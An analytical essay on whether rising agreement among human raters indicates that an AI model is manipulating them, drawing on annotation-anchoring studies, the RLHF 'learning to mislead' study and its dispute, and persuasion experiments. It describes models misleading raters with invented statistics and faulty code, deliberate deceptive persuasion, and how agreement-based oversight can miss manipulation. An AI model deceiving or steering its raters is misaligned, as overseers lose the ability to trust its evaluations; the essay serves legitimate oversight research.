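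Part of the higher score might be deserved. With 20 labels to consider, people easily overlook one, and a suggestion can remind them of it. We can't tell from the experiment how often this happened, because the task has no correct answers apart from people's judgments. But the choice of answer key can change what a researcher concludes about the world. Unaided majorities found 4 quotes in which people based health decisions on data. Majorities who had seen GPT-4's suggestions as text found 19, which turned the rarest personal motive for vaccination into one of the common ones.

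Scoring one model against another model's labels might not solve the problem. When Schroeder and colleagues used GPT-4's labels as the answer key, Llama scored 0.62, so the two models were closer to each other than either was to the unaided annotators. Both models may have applied the labels in a way that people did not.

Expertise doesn't prevent the circularity either. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four specialists in international policy assigned topics to paragraphs of interviews about AI in India. Each worked on one interview unaided and on another with GPT-4's suggestions. Kappa between expert and model averaged 0.44 without suggestions and 0.72 with them. The study had only four experts, but in all four interviews the expert who saw the suggestions agreed with GPT-4 more than the expert who did not. GPT-4's measured precision rose from 44 to 71 percent, again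 without any change in its answers.

The simplest protection is to collect people's own labels before they see the model's. The annotators for *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a test of social bias in conversations with language models, first labelled examples using only the guidelines. They then returned to the cases where they differed from an AI judge, read its label and explanation, and decided whether the label was acceptable. They accepted many of the judge's labels, but the paper bases its agreement scores on the annotators' original labels and warns against treating the later decisions as an independent measure.

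The same circularity can affect training. If raters see a model's verdict on an output before giving their own, a reward model trained on their choices learns partly from the model it is meant to correct. High agreement among the raters would make such data look especially reliable.

### Do people also agree more with one another?

Two studies from 2026 directly measured agreement between people, which is different from how closely people match a model. In *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?*, Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026) asked people to label social media comments about the housing market by how concerned the writer was, what the writer thought affected prices, and what the writer thought would make things better or worse. The annotators worked unaided in one round, and in a later round they corrected labels that a language model had filled in.

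The annotators agreed much more in the later round. They also used the labels in different proportions and combined them differently. Differences between the two rounds' comments could have caused these changes, but then the model's own labels should have changed too, and Francis and colleagues found no similar change in them. Practice is another possible cause, since the same people had already done the task once, but practice alone barely raised agreement in Markiewicz and colleagues' study. The model's labels therefore probably caused most of the rise, though confirming this would have required a group that worked unaided in both rounds.

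A pilot study by Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026), *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, found a much smaller effect. Eighteen university volunteers watched videos that resembled surveillance footage, marked when each event began and ended, and labelled it normal or abnormal. Each volunteer worked on ten videos, five of which came with segments and labels proposed by an AI system. Six people labelled each of the 30 videos, three with proposals and three without.

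The researchers compared people's work using adjusted mutual information, which is 1 when two people divide and label a video identically and about 0 when they match only by chance. The score was 0.62 between people who worked unaided and 0.67 between people who saw the proposals.

People converged mostly on timing. With the proposals, the standard deviation of people's end times for the same event fell from 2.10 to 1.21, and that of their start times fell from 1.10 to 0.80. The variety of labels hardly changed, and people varied more in how many segments they divided a video into. If two people agree that a fight took place, little is lost when a shared proposal removes a difference of a second or two in when they say it ended. More would be lost if the proposal stopped one of them from calling the event normal.

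The volunteers left only 24 percent of the proposed segments unchanged and relabelled about half. As Gutiérrez and colleagues acknowledge, a suggestion can still anchor people who edit it, because they may adjust the model's version when they would have made a quite different one on their own.

The study also compared each person's work with a consensus of all six people who had labelled the video. The scores were nearly identical, at 0.64 with proposals and 0.63 without. An earlier version, *An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage* (2025), concluded that the proposals did not distort people's judgment. That conclusion was too strong, because half of the people behind each consensus had seen the proposals. If the proposals had misled them, the consensus would have shifted too, and their work would still have looked close to it. This is a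 milder form of the circularity in Schroeder and colleagues' F1 scores. The 2026 version claims only that there was no large overall shift away from the consensus, and adds that this doesn't rule out anchoring. A consensus from a separate group who had never seen the proposals would be a better test.

*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) also found a small effect. Two annotators checked a model's yes-or-no labels for the emotions in 40 short texts, and they agreed with each other and with the model 70 to 80 percent of the time. When they later worked without the model's labels, agreement fell only slightly, but the work took about 50 percent longer. But they had already seen the model's labels and may have kept applying standards they learned from them. The researchers returned to the faster method of checking the model's labels for the next 160 texts.

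People can rely on the same model without agreeing more. In an earlier stage of Choi and colleagues' study, the policy experts listed the topics they found in interviews. The two who had GPT-4's list mostly kept topics from it, but they named 20 different topics between them and had only 6 in common. The two unaided experts named 27 and had 8 in common, so the overlap was about 30 percent for both pairs. The comparison is rough because the experts seem to have read different interviews. Still, people can choose different parts of a long list of suggestions, which they can't do with a single suggested verdict.

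### Why the effect varies, and why it isn't manipulation

All of these studies gave people a model's answers and left the final decision to them. Their results are hard to compare because the studies used different tasks, people and measures. A model probably influences people more on open questions of interpretation than on the timing of an event. That would fit the large effect among the housing annotators and the small one among the video volunteers, but not the small effect on emotion labels. The policy experts followed the model about as readily as one might expect of crowdworkers, but no study gave both groups the same task, so it is unclear how much expertise protects against influence. GPT-4 is also now an old model. People would have better reason to follow a stronger one, and they might also check it less.

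None of the experiments shows manipulation. The researchers displayed the suggestions openly, and people could ignore them. No model was trying to win these annotators' approval, and none gave arguments, which might have influenced people differently. Anchoring comes close to one definition of manipulation, influence that bypasses a person's reasoning. But an annotator may also accept a label because it points to something real they had missed, and the recorded label would be the same either way. A model that manipulated its raters, for instance by suggesting verdicts that favoured its own outputs, could produce the same convergence.

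An overseer therefore needs to know what the raters saw. If a developer adds an AI assistant to the rating tool, or raters start consulting a chatbot on their own, agreement may rise a great deal even though no model is pursuing a goal. The overseer can measure this influence as the researchers did, by giving the same items to exposed and unexposed raters. A gap between the two groups would show that the suggestions changed people's judgments, but not whether those judgments improved.

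## Does persuading raters of something false always raise their agreement?

Persuading raters of something false can lower their agreement, because it may first split a majority who were right. Suppose 30 percent of raters approve a wrong answer and 70 percent reject it. The chance that two randomly chosen raters agree is then 0.58. If a model persuades more raters until half approve, agreement falls to 0.50, although more people are now wrong. Agreement exceeds its original level only when more than 70 percent approve. An overseer therefore can't treat steady or falling agreement as proof that nobody is misleading the raters.

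Testing this idea takes tasks with known answers, which most of the labelling experiments lacked.

### Raters who approved more wrong answers

Wen and colleagues asked people to judge a model's outputs before and after RLHF, on two tasks where the researchers knew which outputs were correct. The models were small and are now old, so the study's figures are a poor guide to how often a current model would mislead people.

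In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. The correct answers, or gold labels, came from groups of three to five people who worked without a time limit. In the programming task, the model wrote Python programs. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to evaluate each program and could run it on tests they wrote. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

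The raters earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model they were judging. Wen and colleagues had also dismissed applicants who were careless or who simply went along with the model's arguments, so the remaining raters were probably harder to mislead than most people.

Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, once with a reward model built for this task and once with one built from the general preferences of people who compare chatbots online. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points for both versions and for the programs, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. To see how often raters fell for mistakes, they looked only at questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Approval of these wrong answers rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent with the task-specific reward and from 46.7 to 70.2 percent with the general one.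 For wrong programs, it rose from 29.6 to 47.9 percent.

The trained model's mistakes were harder to catch. In one case it supported a wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and a rater cited them as the reason for agreeing. In another, a faulty program passed all four of a rater's tests, and the rater was certain it was correct, although it passed only 27 percent of the benchmark's tests. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones, so laziness doesn't seem to explain their errors.

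### A dispute over why the model misled people

Wen and colleagues presented their training as standard practice. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the Evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" Valid?*, dispute this after examining the code. The training program cut each story from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to about 480. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough to settle the question, and it classified 86 to 89 percent of them as insufficient. The reward model never received the story. The model being trained therefore often lacked the information needed to find the right answer, and the reward model could score only how convincing an argument sounded.

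When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup for the reading task with the general reward, accuracy fell slightly while the reward rose. They then ran the training again with the full stories, using a newer model that could read texts of that length and asking it to reason before it answered. This time, accuracy rose to more than 70 percent as the reward increased.

They conclude that the missing text entirely explains the original pattern, but one of their own tests contradicts this. When they shortened the stories again but kept the new model and instructions, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the change of model or instructions must have mattered too. They did not rerun the study with human raters or retrain the model on programs. For the programming task, they found that the study's code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions,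 but said they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect.

Wen and colleagues replied that flawed reward models were part of the design. They said they had not instructed or trained the model to deceive anyone, or explicitly rewarded deception. They argued that shortened inputs are common in popular training software and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. Withholding the story from the reward model was meant to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. They accept that what counts as unintended deception is debatable, but stand by their claim.

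The reply's point about reward models is reasonable, because they always have flaws. Its argument about the shortened stories is less convincing, because a model that can't find the right answer has little to gain from trying, and the original paper didn't mention the problem. The study is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead. But the dispute is about why the model became misleading, not whether people were misled. The human raters had the whole passage and approved more wrong answers anyway, so their verdicts are still useful for studying how agreement changes when mistakes become more convincing.

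### What the errors imply about agreement

Wen and colleagues didn't report how often raters agreed about the wrong outputs. The formula from the first section, p² + (1 − p)², gives a rough estimate, with p as the share of wrong outputs that raters approved. For programs, estimated agreement fell from 0.296² + 0.704² = 0.58 before training to 0.479² + 0.521² = 0.50 after. The last column of the table gives the approval rate above which agreement would exceed its starting level.

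| Task | Implied agreement before training | Implied agreement after training | Approval needed for a rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 0.52 | 0.55 | 59% |
| Reading, general reward | 0.50 | 0.58 | 53% |
| Programs | 0.58 | 0.50 | 70% |

In the reading task, raters approved about 24 percentage points more of the wrong answers, but implied agreement rose by only 0.03 with one reward and 0.08 with the other. An overseer could easily overlook changes that small. For programs, implied agreement fell because the student raters rejected most of the faulty programs at first and later split almost evenly.

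These figures are only illustrative because they assume that every wrong output is equally likely to fool a rater. Raters agree more than the formula implies if some mistakes fool nearly everyone and others fool nobody. If 48 percent of the wrong programs fooled every rater and the rest fooled none, raters would agree perfectly. Real agreement was therefore probably higher than the table shows, and it could even have changed in the opposite direction from the table's figures. Wen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.63 between different people's ratings of programs, which suggests that programs varied a good deal in how acceptable they looked. But that correlation covers wrong and correct programs together, so it can't be used to adjust the table.

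### How many raters a model must win over

The turning point can be calculated for any starting level. Let q be the share of raters who approve a wrong answer at first, and let s be the share of the remaining raters whom the model then persuades. Approval becomes q + s(1 − q). Since agreement is the same at any approval rate p as at 1 − p, a group that starts with a correct majority agrees more than before only if approval passes 1 − q. That requires

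s > (1 − 2q) / (1 − q).

| Raters who approve the wrong answer at first | Agreement at first | Share of the others the model must persuade before agreement rises |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.82 | 89% |
| 20% | 0.68 | 75% |
| 30% | 0.58 | 57% |
| 40% | 0.52 | 33% |
| 50% | 0.50 | any |

The more accurate the raters were initially, the more of them a model can mislead before agreement rises above its original level. If nine in ten raters would have caught a mistake, a model could persuade most of them to miss it and agreement would still be lower than before. If raters were evenly split, agreement would rise as soon as the model persuaded anyone. The same is true if most raters were already wrong, because the model would be adding to the majority.

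The timing of measurements matters too. Agreement can fall and then recover as a model misleads more raters, just as it can when raters learn to judge a tricky item. If approval of a wrong answer rose from 20 to 80 percent, an overseer who measured agreement only at the start and end would see no change, because 80 percent of raters would be on the same side both times.

An overseer also rarely knows which outputs are wrong, and agreement across all outputs can rise even when agreement on the wrong ones falls. Suppose half of a model's outputs are correct, and the model becomes more convincing about everything. Approval of correct outputs rises from 80 to 90 percent, and approval of wrong ones rises from 30 to 50 percent. Agreement rises from 0.68 to 0.82 on the correct outputs and falls from 0.58 to 0.50 on the wrong ones. Across all outputs, agreement rises slightly, from 0.63 to 0.66,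 but kappa falls from 0.25 to 0.19 because the raters distinguish less sharply between correct and wrong outputs.

### A quiz in which deception divided people

A second experiment points to the same conclusion, and it compares persuasion toward false answers with persuasion toward true ones. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-choice questions and paid them for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone. Others chatted about each question with a persuader, either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

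People who worked alone got 70.2 percent of the questions right. Accuracy rose to 82.4 percent when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1 percent when it argued for the wrong one. If we treat all questions as alike, agreement would be 0.58 for people working alone, 0.71 for those Claude helped and 0.51 for those it tried to deceive. In a follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, deception reduced accuracy from 75.3 to 57.8 percent, which implies a fall in agreement from 0.63 to 0.51.

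In this quiz, honest persuasion would have raised agreement and deception would have lowered it, because most people could already answer most of the questions. An overseer watching for convergence would expect the opposite. On questions that most people get wrong on their own, deception would raise agreement and honest help would at first lower it.

People also became harder to deceive as the quiz went on. The share who followed Claude to a wrong answer fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while the share who followed it to a right answer didn't fall significantly. Liu and colleagues suggest that participants learned to distrust Claude after catching it in an error. Raters might learn the same distrust, which would make it harder for a model to persuade enough of them to raise agreement. But the participants knew from the start that the advice might be unhelpful, and Claude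 argued for the wrong answer about half the time. Raters would have fewer chances to learn to distrust a model that misled them only occasionally.

### Why persuasion often stops partway

Some people are easier to persuade than others, so agreement rises later than it would if a persuasive model influenced everyone equally. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, some participants always gave the answer Claude argued for, and at least one did so only 10 percent of the time. Training the model increased the error rates of 71 to 90 percent of Wen and colleagues' raters, depending on the task and reward, but not those of the rest. If a model always persuades half of a group and never persuades the other half, agreement settles at about 0.50.

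*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) reports a similarly uneven response to a model that was trying to manipulate people. Participants' beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points towards the model's goal on a scale from 0 to 100, but the standard deviation of these shifts was 25 points. When the interface pointed out manipulative tactics during the conversation, the average shift fell to 3.3 points. The standard deviation was still 22.6, so much of the variation probably had little to do with how easily the model swayed each person. People may answer the same question differently on two occasions.

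### How persuasive models are, and at what cost to accuracy

The largest studies of AI persuasion show how much a conversation with a fairly recent model can change people's political opinions, and whether the most persuasive models are also accurate. But the participants weren't rating outputs, and many of the questions had no correct answer.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 models. Each participant discussed one of 707 political issues with a model instructed to persuade them. The researchers then compared participants' opinions, on a 0–100 scale, with those of people who had not had such a conversation. The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinion by about 12 points. The researchers estimate that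 combining the most effective model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who disagreed at first. Between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that 30 percent of claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive conditions, compared with an average of 16 percent. They checked over 466,000 claims, mostly using an AI model whose ratings closely tracked those of professional fact-checkers. When the March version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts and evidence, which was generally the most persuasive approach, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

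One part of the study resembles RLHF. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then had other models generate at least 12 possible replies at each turn and send the one with the highest score. With open-source models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The reward model scored replies for persuasiveness, not truth, so it did not penalize claims for being false.

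The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. Models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims, whether true or false, and a model that makes many claims quickly may get more of them wrong. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. This suggests that training a model for raters' approval could lead it to give them many false beliefs as a side effect, even if lying brought no extra reward.

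*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested newer models with 19,145 people in the United States. A conversation with a model raised support for letting illegal immigrants qualify for lower, in-state college fees by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 14 for a campaign video. The study did not measure whether the models' claims were accurate. It also found no general advantage in telling models to rely on information, so Hackenburg and colleagues' result on that point may depend on the model.

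In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues had four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, argue against whatever view each person already held. The average effects ranged from 12 percentage points for Grok 4 to 19 for Claude. This kind of persuasion can change many minds with almost no effect on agreement. Claude moved opponents of a policy towards support by 26 points and supporters towards opposition by 12. If we treat those averages as the share of people who switched sides, in a group of 100 who started evenly split, 13 opponents would become supporters and 6 supporters would become opponents. Nineteen people would have changed their minds, but agreement would rise only from 0.50 to 0.51.

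It is unclear how far these results apply to raters. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* notes that outside an experiment, few people may be willing to have a long political conversation with a chatbot. That limit matters less for raters, who are paid to read what a model writes. But they usually read a single answer rather than have a conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that a written message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, compared with 9.0 for a conversation. Raters may also be able to check a program or a factual answer in ways that people can't check a political opinion.

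### When persuasion brings people together

A model can make people's opinions converge by drawing both sides towards the same position. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, asked 811 Americans how much their country should support Ukraine, on a scale from 1 to 7. The study excluded people who chose the midpoint, so every participant leaned to one side. Some then spent up to six minutes talking to a version of GPT-4o that tried to move them towards the midpoint, using arguments Walter had checked for accuracy. Others talked to a neutral chatbot.

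After the persuasive conversations, the gap between the average liberal and the average conservative shrank by 15 percent, from 1.86 to 1.58 points, while the gap in the neutral group did not change. Participants' opinions also moved closer to the midpoint, and Walter could still detect this shift a month later. Most people did not change their answer, so the convergence came from a minority.

This convergence might not appear in approve-or-reject labels, because someone who moves from 6 to 5 has come closer to the other side but would still give the same label. The choice of measure also matters for Hackenburg and colleagues' results. A move from 10 to 36 out of 100 is a bigger change of mind than a move from 45 to 55, but only the second crosses the middle of the scale.

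In a second experiment, on immigration, Walter compared the chatbot with human persuaders and with a written list of the same arguments. The written list produced the largest shift, but none of the three was significantly more effective than the others. So even when persuasion explains a rise in agreement, it may not have required a sophisticated conversation, since a fixed text that everyone reads can have a similar effect.

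Talking to a model can also move people's opinions further apart, as happened in Chen and colleagues' second experiment, where the models pushed people in opposite directions. Walter's chatbot, by contrast, had the same goal for everyone. A model trained for approval also has a single goal, because it is rewarded whenever any rater approves. That would tend to bring raters' verdicts together eventually, but if most raters had been rejecting its mistakes, disagreement would have to rise first as some began to approve.

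## How strong is rising agreement as evidence of manipulation?

A rise in agreement is strong evidence of manipulation only if it would seldom happen without manipulation. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability after a new observation, makes this exact. Its simplest form uses odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio.

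The likelihood ratio here is how many times more probable a rise in agreement is if the model is manipulating its raters than if it isn't.

### What a single rise is worth

The following example uses invented figures. Suppose an overseer initially thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a model is manipulating its raters, which gives odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. Suppose also that agreement would rise 60 percent of the time with manipulation and 40 percent of the time without it. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, so a rise in agreement increases the odds to 0.079, a probability of about 7 percent.

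Now suppose the overseer has checked for innocent causes, such as better outputs and clearer guidelines, and they don't account for the rise. If an unexplained rise would happen only 10 percent of the time without manipulation, the likelihood ratio is 6 and the probability of manipulation goes from 5 percent to about 24 percent. The table adds two more cases with the same starting probability.

| Chance of a rise with manipulation | Chance of a rise without it | Probability of manipulation after a rise | Probability if there is no rise |
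|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 7% | 3% |
| 100% | 40% | 12% | 0% |
| 60% | 10% | 24% | 2% |
| 30% | 40% | 4% | 6% |

Learning how often innocent causes raise agreement would help more than learning how often manipulation does. Even if manipulation always raised agreement, a rise would bring the probability of manipulation to only 12 percent if innocent causes still produced a rise 40 percent of the time. In the last row, manipulation raises agreement less often than innocent causes do, as it might when it splits raters who were mostly right. A rise would then make manipulation slightly less likely.

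An overseer could estimate the chance of an innocent rise by counting how often, in past records, agreement rose when manipulation was implausible, such as when raters judged text by people or by much weaker models. A starting probability of 30 percent would rise to 39 percent in the first row and 72 percent in the third. Two overseers with different starting probabilities could therefore accept the same evidence and still disagree about whether to act.

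The 24 percent figure also assumes, perhaps too generously, that the overseer won't explain away a rise caused by manipulation. A model can become more accurate and more misleading in the same round of training, and the overseer might then attribute the rise to better outputs. If this happened in half of the cases where manipulation raised agreement, the 60 percent would fall to 30 percent, and the probability of manipulation after an unexplained rise would be 14 percent.

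A rise in agreement is evidence of manipulation only if manipulation would produce a rise of that size more often than other causes would. A large rise therefore isn't automatically stronger evidence than a small one. In the hate-speech experiment described earlier, detailed guidelines made a very large difference with no model involved.

### Why ten rises may count as one

Rising agreement in ten teams of raters may be little stronger as evidence of manipulation than rising agreement in one, because the rises may share a cause. If every team received the same new guidelines, or read outputs from the same persuasive model, a rise in one team would make a rise in the others almost certain. If a single rise has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the first team raises the overseer's probability of manipulation from 5 to about 7 percent, and the other nine add little. An overseer who multiplied all ten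 ratios together would arrive at 75 percent by wrongly treating the rises as independent evidence.

People make a similar mistake when they assume that an answer must be right because 90 of 100 raters approved it. The best-known argument for trusting large groups is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under those assumptions, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each rater is right 60 percent of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right 75 percent of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 is right 98 percent of the time.

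The weak point is the assumption that raters judge independently, which can fail even if they work alone and never see one another's verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that secret voting stops one vote from influencing another, but votes are still correlated through common causes such as shared evidence, a shared way of thinking about the problem, and even heat or noise in the room.

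Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, give the example of a jury whose members are more inclined to see the good in a defendant on sunny days. Even if we know that the defendant is innocent, one juror's vote to acquit suggests that the weather is good, and therefore that the next juror is more likely to acquit too. A persuasive argument from a model can influence raters in the same way. Even if an overseer knows that an answer is wrong, one rater's approval suggests that the argument for it is convincing and that other raters will approve it too.

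One can partly rescue Condorcet's theorem by considering only cases with the same common causes. Among raters who have all read the same argument, individual differences may be independent. But if the argument is misleading, most of those raters may be wrong, and adding more of them makes a wrong majority more likely. The encyclopedia calls this a tension between independence and competence, because holding more of the shared circumstances fixed makes it more plausible that voters are independent but less plausible that they are usually right in every set of circumstances.

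Suppose that on 80 percent of answers each rater is right with probability 0.7, and that on the other 20 percent a misleading argument lowers this to 0.3. The average rater is right 62 percent of the time. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy levels off at 80 percent, because the majority is wrong about nearly every answer that has a misleading argument. If raters with the same average accuracy made independent errors, the majority of a large enough group would almost never be wrong. Raters would agree just as often on answers with a misleading argument as on the rest.

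### The effective number of raters

Statisticians measure the loss from correlation with an effective number, the number of independent raters who would provide as much information as the actual group. If n is the number of raters and r is the average correlation between them,

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If one verdict has variance v, the average of n independent verdicts has variance v/n. When each pair of verdicts has correlation r, the variance of the average is v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, which is larger. The effective number is the number of independent verdicts whose average would have this same variance.

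With 100 raters and a correlation r of 0.2, the effective number is 100/20.8, or about 5. Doubling the group to 200 barely changes it, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r.

| Correlation | 5 raters | 20 raters | 100 raters | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.2 | 10.3 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

Correlation between raters also makes approval rates less stable. If 100 independent raters each had an even chance of approving an answer, the standard deviation of their approval rate would be 5 percentage points. If their judgments had a correlation of 0.2, it would be 23 points. An overseer who assumed independence could mistake an ordinary swing for an unusual one.

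The correlation that matters here is between raters' mistakes, and an overseer can't work it out from kappa alone. Raters who always gave the right verdict would have a kappa of 1 but would share no mistakes. To separate shared mistakes from shared knowledge, the overseer has to compare verdicts on items that have the same correct answer, which requires knowing the correct answers to at least some items. If a shared source of error raised the correlation from 0.05 to 0.2, the effective number of independent raters in a group of 100 would fall from about 17 to 5. The raters would also agree more often, which would make the group look more reliable even though it had become less reliable.

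Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine AI judges from seven model families. The judges decided how pairs of sentences were logically related, and 100 people had already labelled each pair. In the main test of 1,000 pairs, the average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about two independent judges. Their unanimous answers were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent if the judges had been independent. Repeated ratings from one model can be worth even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that ten ratings by the same model were worth between one and two independent ratings.

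Kohli also estimated that ten human labels were worth about four to six independent ones. That implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16, so even an unlimited number of similar people would be worth no more than about 6 to 12 independent ones. No model had tried to influence these people, which suggests that some correlation is normal. The estimate is probably too high, though, because Kohli used the majority view of the same 100 people as the correct answer, so a mistake most of them shared counted as correct.

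### Followers add no evidence

The effective number describes a group on average. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman offers laypeople a way to decide whether a particular person's agreement adds anything when many supposed experts agree. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, their agreement supports a claim no more than the guru's word alone. Hearing a rumour from a fourth person also adds nothing if all four are uncritically repeating the same story.

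Goldman uses Bayes' rule to explain why. When two people support a claim, the likelihood ratio for both together is the ratio for one of them multiplied by this ratio for the other:

chance that the other agrees if the claim is true / chance that the other agrees if it is false.

Both chances assume that the first person has already supported the claim. If they are equal, the ratio is 1 and the extra agreement is not evidence for the claim. Even a follower who agrees with the guru only 80 percent of the time adds no evidence if that rate is the same whether the guru is right or wrong.

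Suppose a rater approves 80 percent of correct programs and 40 percent of faulty ones, so an approval has a likelihood ratio of 2. If a program was equally likely to be correct or faulty, one approval raises the probability that it is correct to 67 percent. A second approval from an equally accurate, independent rater would raise it to 80 percent, but approvals from a hundred raters who simply copy the first would leave it at 67 percent.

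A minority can therefore outweigh a majority. Suppose eight raters approve a program, but seven of them just follow the eighth. Two others run the program independently and reject it. If these two are as accurate as the eighth rater, each rejects 60 percent of faulty programs and 20 percent of correct ones, so each rejection divides the odds that the program is correct by 3. Those odds are then 2/9, a probability of 18 percent, although 80 percent of the raters approved the program.

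If raters all rely on one model and accept its recommendation equally often whether it is right or wrong, their approval adds no evidence beyond the recommendation itself. Dietrich and Spiekermann similarly conclude that when voters blindly follow one opinion leader, the majority is no more likely to be right than the leader.

According to Goldman, people who have heard someone else's view can still add evidence by agreeing with it, as long as they might have rejected the view if it were false. They could reach the same conclusion by a completely separate route, such as their own experiment, or examine the other person's reasons for flaws. A rater who reads a model's explanation and then tests the code would qualify, provided the tests are good enough to catch a mistake. One of Wen and colleagues' raters was reassured about a faulty program by tests that missed the mistake.

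Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. Followers' agreement might count as evidence when they have chosen their leader well. If raters could pick from several AI assistants, and most chose the one whose advice had proved right before, their choice would be some evidence that its advice was good. This matters less when a developer gives everyone the same assistant.

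Goldman's argument undermines agreement as evidence that a verdict is right, but it doesn't make agreement evidence of manipulation. If raters followed a model that was honest and usually correct, their labels would be just as uniform as if they followed a manipulative one.

### Is shared knowledge the best explanation?

In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller (2013) argues that outsiders may infer that a view is true from a community's agreement on it when shared knowledge is the best explanation of that agreement. They must therefore rule out other explanations. The community may be right by luck, like a person who reads the correct time from a broken watch. Its members may be presenting a united front, as American geneticists did in a 1956 report that concealed their disagreements about safe levels of radiation. Or something may be misleading them, systematically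 or deliberately, in a way they are unlikely to discover by themselves. Miller calls this epistemic misfortune, and manipulated raters would be a clear case of it.

Miller proposes that knowledge is the best explanation of agreement when three conditions hold together: people share standards of evidence, they rely on varied lines of evidence that appear to support the same conclusion, and they are socially diverse. Each condition is a matter of degree. Miller had scientific communities in mind, so applying the conditions to raters is an analogy, but it helps show what is missing when a group of raters shares one model.

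Agreement among raters is meaningful when they share a standard. At a United Nations conference in 1994, countries agreed on a text about population policy while interpreting terms such as "family planning" differently. Rating guidelines reduce such differences among raters, and a shared model may reduce them further by explaining to every rater what a good answer looks like. But if the model's explanation makes its own mistakes look like good answers, all the raters will apply the same bad standard. Raters who use the same model can therefore easily share a standard, but that does little to rule out manipulation.

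Varied evidence is harder to judge. A model might support an answer with a quotation, a calculation and a worked example, which look like three separate reasons but have one source if the model invented them all. Miller requires only that the evidence *appear* to fit together, with no visible contrary evidence that people ignore or suppress, because we often can't establish more than that. This makes the condition vulnerable to a model that chooses what raters see. Raters would come closer to meeting it if some consulted the original source, others repeated the calculation, and others worked from their own knowledge.

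Miller adds social diversity because evidence can look varied and still have a common origin. He imagines that several kinds of study all find that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, but that tobacco companies funded all of them. The funding would then explain the agreement better than knowledge would. A consensus that included researchers without such funding would be more convincing.

Raters could come from twenty countries and many professions and still fail this test, because all of them would have read the same model's arguments. A mix of backgrounds helps against a trick that works only on people with a certain background, but if the trick works on nearly everyone, the group would need some raters who had never seen the model's arguments.

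Miller's *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent* describes the philosopher Jacob Stegenga's objection that diversity is unnecessary if the methods of assessing evidence are rigorous enough. His view is plausible for a program with thorough tests, since a faulty program will fail them whoever runs them. It is less plausible for an essay or a piece of advice, because any method of assessing these leaves more room for the rater's own judgment.

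Miller also disagrees with Goldman about independence. Scientists who discuss a problem or divide up the work depend on one another, yet they may reach a better conclusion than they would alone. Discussing difficult answers might likewise make raters' verdicts both more accurate and more correlated, so an overseer shouldn't treat every loss of independence as harmful.

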